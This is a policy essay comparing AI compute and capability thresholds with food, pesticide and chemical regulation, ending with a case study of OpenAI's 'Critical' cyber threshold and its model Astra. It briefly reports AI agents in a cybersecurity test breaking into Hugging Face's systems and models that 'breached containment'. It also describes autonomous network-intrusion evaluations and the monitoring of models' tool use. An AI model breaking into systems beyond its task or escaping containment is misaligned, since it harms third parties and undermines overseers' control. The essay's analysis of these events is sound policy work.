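*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, openly uses existing models as a guide for its thresholds. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, slightly less than DeepSeek-V3 used, and monitor runs above 10^22, a scale at which models "have so far appeared to be innocuous". Its drafters say they would rather limit capabilities directly. Their reasoning is still closer to a food regulator's than the reasoning behind the enacted laws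 is, because they looked for a scale at which models seem to have done no harm.

A threshold chosen by looking at the models of 2023 becomes circular only if someone updates it by looking at the models of 2026.

### Which way should the threshold move?

The pressure to update thresholds comes mostly from the number of models above them. According to Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 operations in April 2025, and two exceeded 10^26. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that around 30 models would exceed 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by 2030. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to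 raise the threshold or cope with a large number of models.

However, developers keep getting the same capability from less compute. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* says efficiency has historically doubled about every 16 months. At that pace, a model trained three years after the EU agreed on its threshold would need about a fifth of the compute to match a model from 2023. The threshold would have to fall to keep covering models with the same capability.

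According to Epoch AI's trend, the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, regulators would have to raise the threshold roughly a hundredfold over the same three years to keep it at a constant ratio to the largest run.

| Aim | EU threshold after three years |
|---|---|
| Catch any model as capable as those at the threshold in 2023 | About 2 × 10^24 |
| Stay the same distance from the largest training run | About 10^27 |

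These two figures differ by a factor of more than 450, and people describe a move towards either one as "updating" the threshold. The law doesn't settle which direction is right. Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend its thresholds in light of developments such as "algorithmic improvements", which would justify a lower number. But the Commission must do this when necessary for the thresholds "to reflect the state of the art", which would justify a higher one.

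If the purpose is to catch dangerous models, regulators should lower the threshold, just as a food regulator would lower the limit on a contaminant that was becoming more potent every year.

Regulators could still reasonably conclude, after years of public use of models like GPT-4, that this level of capability doesn't need special scrutiny, and raise the threshold for that reason. They should then state that conclusion, publish the evidence, and base the new threshold on what those models can and can't do. If too many models now qualify, that is a reason to hire more staff or simplify the duties, but it doesn't show whether the models are safe.

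### Capability that training compute misses

The efficiency trend is gradual, but a developer can also make a large improvement using methods that the compute count partly or wholly omits. One is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Suppose a model trained with 10^26 operations produces the examples for one trained with 10^24. If regulators count only the small model's training, it looks a hundred times less significant than the large model, even if it has learned much of what the large model can do. Adding the large model's compute would fix this case, but almost every new model learns from some AI-written text on the internet, so the same rule could add other models' compute to almost every count.

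Developers can also use more compute after training, by letting a model reason for longer or try a problem many times when people use it. In an illustration from *Beyond Training* (2026), a capability that would require 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately might require only 10^24 in a model given this extra compute. *Beyond Training* found no regime that attaches duties to compute at the time of use. California's threshold includes reinforcement learning, so it counts the compute used to teach a model to reason at length, but not the compute used when the model reasons for its users.

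A compute threshold relies on the relationship between a model's training compute and its test scores. Epoch AI's database offers indirect evidence that extra compute at the time of use may have changed this relationship. For this reason, Epoch AI's researchers refused to estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and other reasoning models from their test scores.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor had requested, lists DeepSeek's R1 among noteworthy frontier models. R1 is a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, whose training used only a third of the compute set as the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the threshold California later adopted. To cross even the EU threshold, R1's additional training would have had to use twice as much compute as V3's original run. One of the most capable models of early 2025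 was therefore probably in the group that both laws presume to need no special scrutiny.

### The European Commission's powers

Article 51 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It can consider the model's test results, the size of its training data, its energy use and its reach. The Act presumes a high market impact when a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

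Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The evaluation unit started with 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is about one person for each of the 33 models that Epoch AI had counted above the threshold by mid-2025, which leaves few people to search for dangerous models below the threshold.

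The Commission can change the threshold without a new vote on the Act, but it has been slow to do so. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported both a revised threshold and a way to rebut the presumption. In October 2025 the Commission's research centre published *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, in which Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed regular reviews and a framework for adjusting the threshold. Six months later the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

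The scientific panel, whose members the Commission appointed in June 2026, met in Brussels on 23 November. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes the first enforcement actions and requests to OpenAI and Anthropic for information about models that had breached containment, but mentions no change to the threshold. The panel's early work on dangerous capabilities may be more useful than a new number, because the Commission needs evidence of such capabilities to designate a model trained with little compute.

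### Why lawmakers count compute anyway

*Training Compute Thresholds*, published by GovAI, argues that training compute is the most suitable measure currently available for deciding which models to examine more closely. It correlates with capability, developers know it early, and outsiders such as data-centre operators could in principle verify it. Erben and colleagues propose that companies notify the regulator when they commit the resources for a training run, before the model exists. This would give the regulator more warning than any test of the finished model could.

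A high threshold also exempts small developers. Epoch AI cites comments from Anthropic suggesting that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which took an estimated 3.4 × 10^25 operations to train, cost a few tens of millions of dollars. A university laboratory won't spend that much without knowing it, so it can tell without legal advice that the EU's systemic-risk rules don't apply to it.

Bommasani and colleagues accept these advantages but recommend that lawmakers never use compute alone. Different types of model need very different amounts of compute, and the total doesn't reflect how a company releases a model or who uses it. They conclude that compute may work best as an "initial filter", an easy way to find developers who may warrant more scrutiny. GovAI's paper reaches much the same conclusion, so the two sides mostly disagree about how far regulators can rely on the filter.

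A compute threshold has a drawback even when the law's duties are light, because the law will produce very little evidence about the models it exempts. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study led by Scott Singer, describes California's SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future laws, and treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the main decisions the state still faces.

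### Other ways to decide who is covered

Bommasani and colleagues sort the possible triggers by what they measure: the developer, the cost of the model, the model's abilities, or its effect on the public. Other proposals compare a model with its competitors.

| Trigger | Does it move when AI improves? | When does the developer know? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount of training compute | No | Before training |
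| Developer's revenue or staff | No | Before training |
| Distance from the leading models | Yes | Before or after training, depending on the measure |
| Score on a test of dangerous abilities | No, if the test and pass mark stay fixed | After training |
| Number of users | No | After release |

A developer's size has little to do with how dangerous its models are. Bommasani and colleagues warn that conventional measures of size could miss DeepSeek, or even OpenAI and Anthropic if lawmakers counted employees, while covering huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. California's legislature added a revenue condition anyway. A start-up with billions from investors and nothing to sell yet could train a model using far more than 10^26 operations and escape most of the law. The condition serves the legitimate aim of protecting small businesses, but regulators shouldn't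 treat it as a measure of risk.

Triggers based on distance from the leading models are circular by design. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that a threshold covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run would catch 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. The Frontier Model Forum's definition covers a general-purpose model that outperforms all those that have been in wide use for at least a year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies its definition to systems no more than a year behind the state of the art.

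An inspectorate with a fixed budget might well want a list that stays the same length, and people understand the newest models least. But by the time a model drops off the list, many more developers may be able to build one like it, so a model that has shown a dangerous ability should keep its safeguards after it leaves.

Test scores are the closest of these measures to actual danger, and they needn't be circular. US law sets a fixed limit on lead in children's products, 100 parts per million, regardless of how much lead other products contain. But regulators trust no AI test as much as they trust tests for lead. Developers also get a score only after training, too late to secure the model while they are building it. And if companies decide for themselves whether the rules apply to them, many may decide that they don't. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier New York AI rule that let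 companies do this and led to widespread "null compliance".

The EU's Digital Services Act already uses reach, placing heavier duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a proposal to use reach for AI models too. A reach threshold suits harms that grow with the number of users, such as misinformation, but would miss a rarely used model that helps one terrorist.

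### What a compute threshold can borrow from food safety

Screening is the sensible part of de minimis practice. A regulator with a few dozen staff can't examine every model, and compute is an easy, early way to choose where to start. But food regulators also claim that a chemical below their limit is very unlikely to do harm, and they support the claim with tests of hundreds of chemicals. Nobody produced a comparable calculation for the compute thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 operations.

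A threshold based on training compute would go out of date. The threshold of toxicological concern works because untested chemicals resemble tested ones and a chemical's toxicity doesn't change over time. But a model trained in 2030 with a given amount of compute below 10^25 operations will be much more capable than one trained with the same amount today.

A regulator could allow for this with something like an uncertainty factor. Suppose tests in 2026 showed that nearly all models trained with less than 10^24 operations gave no more harmful help than the regulator would tolerate. If efficiency doubles every 16 months, it will improve eightfold in four years. A regulator who reviewed the threshold every four years would have to divide 10^24 by eight at the start, while one who reviewed it every year could divide by about 1.7. California's technology department already has to recommend changes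 annually, so the shorter interval is realistic. If efficiency improves faster than it has in the past, both factors would need to be larger.

Extra compute at the time of use could require lowering the threshold by another large factor. In an illustration from *Beyond Training*, it replaced 99% of the training compute, so the threshold would have to be divided by a further 100, bringing it below 10^22. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 by May 2025. A threshold low enough to support the claim that everything beneath it is safe would therefore cover many hundreds of models and no longer save the regulator much work.

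So a practical threshold has to be higher than that, which leaves some dangerous models below it. The regulator can look for them by testing a random sample of exempt models each year, including distilled ones. The tests would give each model as much compute at the time of use as a determined attacker could afford. If several sampled models give more help than the regulator will tolerate, the threshold is too high, even if the largest models were trained with far more compute than it specifies.

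## Precautionary limits: Europe's 0.1 microgram rule for pesticides in water

Since 1980, European lawmakers have applied the same very strict limit of 0.1 micrograms per litre (one part in ten billion) to almost every pesticide in drinking water, whatever its toxicity. This is a precautionary threshold, which regulators impose before anyone has shown harm because they can't rule it out. A compute threshold takes the opposite approach, sparing developers most duties for models that nobody has tested.

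The Drinking Water Inspectorate, the water regulator for England and Wales, inherited the limit and calls it "not a health-based standard". According to its *Pesticides*, the figure reflects what laboratories could measure in 1980 and a general policy of limiting pesticides. The limit effectively meant "none", because laboratories at the time could hardly detect less.

Lawmakers also capped the total for all pesticides in a sample at 0.5 micrograms per litre. Ten pesticides at 0.09 micrograms per litre each would pass individually, but their total of 0.9 would exceed the cap. AI thresholds mostly apply to one model at a time and have no such cap.

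*Regulatory limits for pesticide residues in water*, a technical report by the international chemistry body IUPAC, lists four possible bases for a limit: a no-effect level divided by a safety factor, the residue that remains when people follow good practice, the smallest amount an analytical method can detect, or a direct decision by lawmakers. The 0.1 microgram rule combines the last two.

### One number for every pesticide

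A health-based limit starts instead from evidence about which doses cause harm. For atrazine, a weedkiller, the World Health Organization (WHO) began with rats, in which 1.8 mg/kg/day was the highest dose that didn't disturb the hormones controlling ovulation. Dividing by the usual safety factor of 100 gives about 0.02 mg/kg/day, or 1.2 mg a day for a person who weighs 60 kg. The WHO allots a fifth of that to drinking water and assumes that people drink two litres a day. This gives 0.12 mg per litre, which the WHO rounds to 100 micrograms.

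| Pesticide | Health-based limit (micrograms per litre) | EU limit |
|---|---|---|
| Glyphosate | 700 (EPA) | 0.1 |
| Atrazine | 100 (WHO) | 0.1 |
| Atrazine | 3 (EPA) | 0.1 |
| 2,4-D | 30 (WHO) | 0.1 |
| Aldrin and dieldrin | 0.03 (WHO) | 0.03 |

The EU's limit is 7,000 times stricter than the EPA's for glyphosate and 30 times stricter for atrazine. The EPA's and WHO's limits for atrazine also differ by a factor of 33, so regulators can still disagree when they base limits on health effects.

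For aldrin and dieldrin, by contrast, a limit of 0.1 micrograms would be too lax, so lawmakers set a stricter, health-based limit for them and two related insecticides. That exception depended on someone already knowing that these chemicals were unusually toxic.

The same two figures now apply to PFAS. The EU's current drinking-water law allows 0.1 micrograms per litre for the sum of twenty PFAS or 0.5 for all PFAS together, and member states can use either limit or both (Halleux, 2026, *Per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances*, a briefing for the European Parliament). A 60 kg woman who drinks two litres a day of water at the 0.1 microgram limit takes in 1.4 micrograms a week. If all of that consisted of the four PFAS covered by EFSA's health-based limit, her intake from water alone would be more than five times that limit.

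For a pesticide that nobody has studied, however, 0.1 micrograms per litre is quite a sensible guess. Someone who drinks two litres a day of water at the limit takes in 0.2 micrograms, close to the 0.15 micrograms a day that food regulators allow for an untested chemical that may damage DNA. The similarity is a coincidence, since the two numbers have unrelated origins. The rule is hardest to defend for well-studied pesticides, because it ignores what toxicologists have learned about them.

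Lawmakers kept the limit anyway, and the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2020/2184* (2020) repeats the figure of 0.10 micrograms for drinking water. According to the European Parliament, new groundwater rules keep a common default for pesticides but let a member state set a stricter or looser limit for an individual pesticide if toxicity data justify it. That seems the better design, because it keeps a strict default when evidence is lacking but lets regulators change the limit when they have evidence.

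### Why lawmakers had to freeze the number

Laboratories can now measure much less than 0.1 micrograms. *Draft List with DWD Pesticides/Metabolites of concern*, a working list of problem pesticides, gives a method for atrazine that reports concentrations down to 0.05 micrograms. If the law had banned any detectable pesticide, water with 0.07 micrograms of atrazine would have passed in 1980 and failed later, though it was no dirtier. American packaging companies had this problem when better instruments undermined the FDA's old letters about "no detectable migration".

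The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 80/778/EEC* (1980) wrote the 0.1 microgram limit for pesticides in water into law. It also created a committee that could update the methods of analysis as science advanced but could not change the limits.

A fixed limit also lets officials see whether contamination is falling. The EU no longer allows farmers to use atrazine, but the draft list records it in some groundwater at 0.10 to 0.15 micrograms per litre. Officials can compare those levels with the 1980 limit and conclude that the problem has continued after the pesticide was withdrawn. They couldn't conclude much from a count of failed samples if regulators had lowered the limit each time instruments improved.

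AI evaluators also have a detection limit, which depends largely on how many times they run a test. If a regulator bars any model that ever completes a certain cyberattack in testing, a model that succeeds in 1% of attempts is more likely to be barred the more times evaluators test it.

| Attempts | Chance that testers see at least one success |
|---|---|
| 30 | 26% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% |

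The same model will probably pass a test with few attempts and almost certainly fail one with many. A regulator can fix this by setting a maximum success rate, say 1%, and requiring 95% confidence that the model stays below it. A developer could then show compliance if the model failed the task 299 times in a row. Further attempts would make the estimate more precise without making the rule stricter.

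Testers also get better at drawing out what a model can do, for example by giving it extra tools or more time. An attacker can often use the same tools, so a score that rises for this reason may reflect real danger, whereas a more sensitive laboratory instrument doesn't make the atrazine in water more poisonous. The division of labour from 1980 still works here, with testers free to update their methods while the permitted success rate stays fixed.

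A fixed limit works only if its unit keeps the same relationship to harm. A microgram of dieldrin is as toxic now as it was in 1980, but a training operation yields more capability every year, so the EU's fixed threshold of 10^25 operations allows increasingly capable models to fall below it. Regulators who want a lasting AI limit should define it by successful attacks or harmful tasks completed rather than by computing power.

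### What European law asks of precaution

The 0.1 microgram rule is older than the EU's official account of precaution. Garnett and Parsons, in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*, describe the principle as a basis for political action against potentially severe or irreversible harm when uncertainty prevents a full analysis of risks or costs. This definition leaves a lot of room for abuse, both by governments that want to protect domestic industries and by overly cautious ones.

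In its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), the European Commission tried to narrow the principle. Precautionary measures should be proportionate to the level of protection that politicians have chosen, treat similar cases alike, and be consistent with earlier measures. Officials should examine the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting. They should review a measure when new data arrive and keep it only while the science remains incomplete or inconclusive. CORDIS's *Communication on precautionary principle now adopted* adds a sixth condition, that a measure should make it possible to assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence.

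The drinking-water limit does poorly on several of these. Toxicologists have studied glyphosate and atrazine for decades, but the limit hasn't changed. It makes more sense as a policy of keeping water clean, which lawmakers are entitled to adopt, than as a provisional answer to a scientific question. But a regulator who sets a precautionary AI threshold and calls it provisional should write down which findings would change it.

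In 2002 the EU's Court of First Instance ruled on how much evidence regulators need to justify a precautionary ban. Farmers had been feeding an antibiotic, virginiamycin, to healthy animals to make them grow faster. The Council banned this use in 1998 because resistant bacteria on farms might pass their resistance to bacteria that infect people. The EU's scientific advisers had concluded that the evidence didn't justify a ban, and Pfizer, the manufacturer, sued to overturn it.

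Pfizer lost the case. The court held that governments can act before a risk is proven or people fall ill, but not on a purely hypothetical risk, one based on conjecture without scientific support. They also can't demand zero risk, a standard no product could meet. If they reject their advisers' conclusions, they need reasons of comparable scientific quality.

For AI, this would probably allow a limit on a capability that no model has yet, but only if the regulator could show measured progress towards it and explain in detail how the capability would lead to harm.

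The EU's 2009 pesticide regulation is stricter. It bars active ingredients that authorities classify as known or presumed causes of genetic mutations. It also bars those that cause cancer or damage reproduction, unless human exposure would be negligible, with a narrow exception for serious threats to crops. As with the Delaney Clause, these bans are based on hazard, so a company can't win approval by calculating that the risk to consumers is tiny.

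Most capability thresholds work similarly, since they are triggered by what a model can do, regardless of who uses it. That is reasonable when the danger is a pathogen that could kill millions, because nobody can calculate the exposure, but it would be excessive for a model that writes slightly better phishing emails. A hazard-based ban also requires evidence, because authorities need test results to classify a pesticide.

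### Who has to prove what

European consumers usually have to show that a product is dangerous, according to *The precautionary principle*, EUR-Lex's summary of the Commission's policy. Medicines, pesticides and food additives are exceptions. When regulators take precautionary action, they can also require a producer to prove that its product is not dangerous, but they have to decide this case by case.

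The EU changed the default for industrial chemicals in 2006 with a regulation called REACH, which bars companies from selling a substance until they have registered it and submitted safety data. This rule, in an article titled "No data, no market", applies to companies that make or import at least one tonne of the substance a year, and the required data increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Registration doesn't mean that officials have found the substance safe.

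The United States used the opposite default for forty years. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 left some 62,000 existing chemicals on the market without requiring new tests. The EPA generally had to show that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk before it could order tests, and this was difficult to show without test data. A company had to notify the agency before producing a new chemical, but it could start production if the agency did not act within 90 days.

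Restricting an existing chemical was even harder, because the EPA had to choose the "least burdensome" adequate measure. The agency spent ten years preparing a ban on asbestos, whose deadly effects were very well documented, but a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in 1991.

Congress rewrote the law in 2016. The EPA must now reach a finding on each new chemical before it goes on sale, so a company can no longer start selling one just because the agency hasn't responded. The agency can order tests more easily, must judge risk without considering cost, and no longer has to pick the least burdensome measure. In 2024 it banned chrysotile, the last type of asbestos still imported into the country. Even so, American companies, unlike European ones, don't have to submit a standard set of safety data for every new chemical.

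A burden of proof is useful for capabilities that haven't appeared because a regulator can assign it without knowing where the danger starts. A rule that bars release without test results requires only a list of tests. Someone must still judge the results, and the American experience suggests that a missed deadline shouldn't count as a pass.

The two ways of reading an uplift trial put the burden of proof on different parties. The regulator carries it under the significance test, and the developer carries it when the upper end of the interval must be below the limit. Nobody can prove that a model is harmless, but a developer can provide evidence that any harmful effect is smaller than a stated amount, which is what the second rule requires.

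### Ten thousand chemicals at once

Even a "no data, no market" rule can be too slow when companies can easily swap one untested chemical for another. The EU's proposed PFAS restriction covers more than 10,000 substances, and Halleux reports that health data exist for fewer than 50 of them.

Regulators first restricted individual PFAS, and manufacturers switched to related chemicals. GenX replaced PFOA in making some plastics, and PFBS replaced PFOS. The EU has since listed both replacements as substances of very high concern, a pattern chemists call regrettable substitution.

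In January 2023, authorities in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden proposed to restrict PFAS as a class. They defined the class by a shared chemical structure, which a chemist can check without a toxicity study. Their main reason for the restriction was persistence. Every PFAS either lasts a very long time in the environment or breaks down into another PFAS that does, so if one later proves toxic, it will be too late to get it back. Halleux cites an estimate that removing and destroying all the PFAS released in a single year would probably cost more than the world's annual economic output.

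The proposal would ban the manufacture, use and sale of PFAS above set concentrations after 18 months. Uses for which alternatives are in development would get five more years, and those with no foreseeable alternative would get twelve. The ban would not cover active ingredients in pesticides and medicines. Companies using fluoropolymers (the plastics in non-stick pans and many seals) under an exemption would have to justify the use in a plan and review that plan every year.

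One small PFAS, trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), gives some support to this approach. It forms when many other PFAS break down, and water companies can remove it only with expensive filtration. In June 2026 the European Chemicals Agency's risk committee recommended classifying it as toxic to reproduction. The class proposal, made more than three years earlier, covers many of the industrial chemicals and refrigerants that turn into TFA.

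The ban is not yet law. The agency's socio-economic committee adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026, almost five and a half years after the formal process began, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*. The committee supports a ban with justified exceptions, and the agency will send its opinions to the Commission by the end of the year, according to ECOticias' *La Agencia Europea de Sustancias y Mezclas Químicas (ECHA) respalda la restricción* (2026). The Commission must then draft the restriction and win the votes of at least 55% of member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. The legislation is expected in early 2027, according to Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026).

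Industry objects that a ban on PFAS could disrupt the supply of medical devices and clean technology. The Commission has moved some way towards this view. In 2020 it promised to end all non-essential uses, but by 2025 it said it was considering a ban on consumer uses, while critical industries continued under strict conditions. Any ban would also have to be enforced, and the European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS* (2026) found that a third of member states carry out no checks to enforce the existing PFAS restrictions in chemicals law.

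AI regulators face the same substitution problem. If they restrict one named model, a developer can fine-tune it, distil it into a smaller one, or release it under another name. A class rule could cover every model derived from one that has crossed a danger threshold, until the developer shows that the derived model no longer has the dangerous ability. Regulators can also define a class by irreversibility, such as models with published weights, which can't be recalled if the model turns out to have abilities nobody foresaw.

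### Can precaution forbid everything?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle gives no guidance because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. If regulators must block anything that might cause serious harm, they must block a new pesticide because it might poison people, but they must also block a ban on it because crops might fail or farmers might switch to something worse. Sunstein thinks people fail to notice this because they concentrate on one vivid danger and overlook the others.

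The overlooked dangers can be large. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down its nuclear power stations and burned more fossil fuel, which raised electricity prices. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) estimated in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* that people then heated their homes less, and that the extra deaths in cold weather outnumbered those from the accident.

Sunstein would still keep a version of precaution for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign reliable probabilities, and he would give extra weight to irreversible harm. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner sets stricter conditions. Decision-makers should choose the option with the least bad worst case only if they lack reliable probabilities, face an outcome they can't accept, and care little about what they might gain from a riskier option. The worst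 cases must also be realistic.

For AI, people disagree most about the last of these conditions. Someone who expects advanced models to cure common diseases cares a lot about the gains, so Gardiner's principle gives that person no reason to stop. The principle fits better when the gain from taking the risk is small, such as when a developer releases a model this month instead of testing it for another month.

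Daniel Steel, another philosopher, answers Sunstein more directly in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). His main requirement is consistency, meaning that the version of the principle that justifies a measure must not also forbid it. Among the measures that pass, regulators should prefer those with fewer harmful side effects.

Suppose a regulator wants to halt the training of more capable models because a catastrophe is conceivable. It is equally conceivable that a halt would give the lead to a careless developer whose model causes the catastrophe. If a conceivable harm is enough evidence, the rule forbids both halting and continuing, which is Sunstein's complaint. The regulator has to raise the standard, perhaps by requiring measured progress towards the capability and a specific route to harm, and then apply it to both sides. Anthropic's argument that a lone pause lets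 the least careful developers set the pace would also have to meet that standard, with evidence of who those developers are, how far behind they are, and what safeguards they have.

Sometimes only one side will still meet the higher standard. When both do, precaution can't settle the matter and the regulator has to compare the risks. The comparison is easiest when only one mistake can be undone. For example, a regulator who delays the publication of a model's weights and turns out to be wrong can allow it a month later.

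## OpenAI's "Critical" cyber threshold: written in 2023, reached in 2026

In December 2023 OpenAI defined a level of hacking ability that it called "Critical" and promised not to keep developing a model at that level without strong protections. Its models at the time were far below that level. On 1 September 2026 the company announced that its model Astra had reached it. Few AI thresholds have had this kind of test, in which a system reaches a level defined years earlier. OpenAI also acted before it knew whether Astra qualified, so the case shows how precaution works in practice.

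### How the wording changed

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set four levels of risk, from Low to Critical, in each of four areas, including cybersecurity. A model was Critical for cybersecurity if, without human help, it could find zero-day flaws, which the software's makers don't yet know about, and write working exploits for them "across all software projects". It was also Critical if it could devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

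In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote the exploit condition and the rules for what must follow.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit condition | Zero-day exploits "across all software projects" | Zero-day exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems" |
| Attack condition | Novel attacks on hardened targets, given only a general goal | Unchanged |
| Developing a Critical model further | Only if safeguards bring the risk down to High or below | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard |
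| Releasing it | Only if safeguards bring the risk down to Medium or below | Only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |

Nobody could have applied the 2023 exploit condition literally, because no tester can try every program, and a single program that the model failed to exploit would have kept it below the threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, objected that the Critical thresholds seemed too high, given how much harm a mistake could do. The 2025 wording lowered the threshold by requiring a model to break into many hardened systems rather than all software. This change made OpenAI's next model more likely to reach the threshold, although outsiders may suspect a company that rewrites a threshold of trying to keep its next model below it.

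But the rules about safeguards became vaguer. In 2023, safeguards had to lower a Critical model's risk by one level before OpenAI could develop the model further and by two before it could release it. The 2025 version dropped the Low and Medium levels and required only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but it doesn't say how low the probability of such harm must be. On a literal reading, the halt on development also ends once OpenAI has written down a Critical standard for safeguards, although a separate rule requires adequate safeguards during development.

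### From warning to release in 27 days

The 2023 framework included a hypothetical example of how OpenAI should respond to such a forecast. In it, staff forecast that a model will become Critical in cybersecurity within six months. The company stops training the model and works on protections, which outside auditors check before the model can reach the Critical level.

The warning came after OpenAI had built the model. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, based on tests over the previous few days and expert assessments. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training. A White House official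 said that OpenAI had told the administration voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the company's latest models. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company restarted a large run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, declared that the model met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. The public version had limits on hacking tasks, while a small group of testers got access for advanced cybersecurity work, with more defenders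 to follow.

The large training run therefore restarted four days before OpenAI declared the threshold crossed. OpenAI took its most disruptive measures while it was still unsure, and the declaration itself changed much less. If OpenAI had waited until it was certain, it would have kept training Astra under weaker security for more than three weeks.

The threshold was not the only reason for the pause. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Path to Astra* links the two-week pause to that incident, though OpenAI says that Astra was not involved. OpenAI also told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Fortune called the pause the first time the company had paused any development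 for safety reasons. The clearest effect of the threshold is a rule OpenAI added on 7 August, which extended monitoring to every use of tools by Astra. OpenAI already monitored training runs and evaluations in which its strongest models used tools.

The company also continued smaller-scale training throughout, though a strict reader would take "halt further development" to rule that out. A regulator that wants a halt should define which activities must stop and which, such as safety research, may continue.

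### What the evidence showed

OpenAI first tested Astra on ExploitBench, a public benchmark that measures whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Astra scored 100%, but a perfect score can't show how far a model's ability extends beyond the test, and some of the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a newer test from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

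Neither test score shows that Astra met the exploit condition, which requires exploiting unknown flaws in many real systems. The two new flaws and the expert assessments are more relevant. In the assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working exploits. But a browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" systems. OpenAI may have more evidence than it published.

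An outside evaluation suggests how much the change from "all" to "many" mattered. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, includes FrontierCyber, a set of challenges in which a model tries to find new flaws in real software and hardware.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
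| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra solved none of the Elite challenges, so on this evidence it would not have met a condition that covered all software. It could still have qualified as Critical under the 2023 attack condition, which OpenAI never changed.

The best public evidence on that condition came three months after the release. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports tests of Astra and its successor on a simulated company network. The institute built the network, called Zero Energy, in consultation with the country's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gave it strong security controls, and did not deliberately leave a way in. Both models broke in on every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

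GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). This result gives 95% confidence that the model's success rate on this network is above 78% (0.78 to the 12th power is about 0.05), but it doesn't support an equally precise estimate for other networks. The testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, which was right for a test of capability. But nobody was defending the network and a set-up error gave the model a head start, both of which probably made the attack easier than it would be against a well-run company.

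### An anchor outside current models

OpenAI defined the threshold by real-world tasks. A model qualifies if it can break into well-defended systems by itself, regardless of its benchmark scores or what other models can do. When Astra reached 100% on ExploitBench, OpenAI had to replace the test but not the threshold. If the company had defined Critical in 2023 as a high score on the best test available, it would probably have needed a new definition as soon as models mastered that test.

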